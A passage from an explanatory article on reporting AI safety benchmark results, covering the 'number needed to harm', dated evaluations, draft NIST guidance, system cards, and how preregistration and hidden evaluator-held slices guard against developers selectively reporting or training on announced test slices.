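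Gringras proposes a similar scorecard, with a table of safe-response rates for every benchmark and configuration and a note on whether the study was preregistered. The scorecard also gives the "number needed to harm," which is 1 divided by the increase in the unsafe rate. Map-reduce raised that rate by 7.3 points, or one additional unsafe response per 14 requests. The number is easy to understand but imprecise when effects are small. The critic raised the unsafe rate by 0.8 points, or one additional unsafe response per 119 requests, with an interval from about one in 67 to one in 500. Reporting the unsafe rates with and without the intervention avoids this problem.

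The date of an evaluation also matters, because hosted models change. Gringras cites an audit he co-wrote, which found that only 18.4% of 4,766 papers on language models explicitly stated this date.

Official guidance on benchmark reporting is at an early stage. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and took comments until 31 March. According to Gringras, the draft doesn't require developers to report safety results in more than one answer format or to test models inside the software they will be used with. His October paper still cites the January draft.

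Developers already publish some results by slice in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, reported an unfavourable slice, the new model's lower score on hateful content, and explained it. However, a table of categories can't by itself show whether the developer chose them before seeing the results. Developers also commonly omit the answer format. None of the major model cards that Gringras had reviewed by February stated which format the safety benchmarks used.

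### Objections to preregistration

Preregistering every internal experiment would be too slow for AI development, since a team may try dozens of prompts in a day and a model may be replaced before anyone finishes a detailed plan. Speed is a weaker reason not to preregister the test that supports a public safety claim. A developer that uses the same slices, weights and margins for every release can write the plan once and publish only the changes. If a new kind of attack appears just before a release, the developer can test it immediately and label the result as unplanned.

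Gringras's study suggests that researchers who commit to a plan can still look for surprises. He had not predicted that map-reduce would strip the answer options from multiple-choice questions. He discovered this while investigating an unexpected loss, and it became one of the study's most useful results. Preregistration would have done harm only if it had stopped him from looking or from publishing what he found.

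Labelling such results as exploratory is enough only if the labels are accurate and readers notice them. Testing on new items provides stronger protection, so the developer in the invented example could check the apparent effect on new long requests. If the developer can't obtain new items, the result should remain exploratory no matter how small its p-value.

A dishonest developer could also register 20 plans and mention only the one that succeeded, or run the test privately and register the plan afterwards. Public registries make the first trick easier to detect if plans remain visible after the study ends. They can't rule out the second, but an outside evaluator can do so by running the test after the registration date.

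The most serious objection to announcing slices in advance is that developers can train for them. Suppose a developer announces tests in four languages and then concentrates its safety training on those four. The unsafe rate falls by 6 points in each of them and by 1 point in each of 16 other languages. The developer reports every planned slice and an improvement of 6 points, but the average improvement across all 20 languages, weighted equally, is 2 points.

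New items in the four announced languages would not expose this, because the model really has improved in those languages. New items can reveal that a model has memorised particular questions, but detecting training aimed at particular slices requires testing on slices the developer didn't know about.

An outside evaluator can hold hidden slices. The evaluator would choose the languages, harm types or formats in advance, lodge a dated copy with a third party, test both arms and report every slice. The dated copy also prevents the evaluator from reporting only the worst results. Komiyama and Maehara propose a similar inspector, and the same test can compare the announced slices with the hidden ones. If effects vary between slices with a standard deviation of 2 points, ten slices of each kind would easily reveal a 5-point gap between the two kinds but would miss a 1.5-point gap about half the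 time.

Held-out slices don't stay hidden for long. A developer that learns its model failed in Amharic can train on Amharic before the next test. That makes the model safer for people who use Amharic, but the slice no longer indicates how the model behaves in languages the evaluator hasn't disclosed. The developer may also be able to read the evaluator's requests in its server logs. The evaluator therefore has to replace the slices regularly and can then publish the old ones.

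The evaluator also needs access to the baseline arm. Testing only the released model shows how safe it is in the hidden slices, but not whether the intervention made it safer. A developer may hesitate to give outsiders a version without its safety training or filters. The developer could instead run that version on its own computers, while the evaluator supplies the requests and scores the responses. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but the developer would be able to see the requests.

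A developer may need both announced and hidden slices, because they are useful for different questions. A company that serves Thai users should announce a Thai slice and train for it, because those users need better behaviour in Thai. Hidden slices are more informative when the company claims that an intervention makes the model safer in general.
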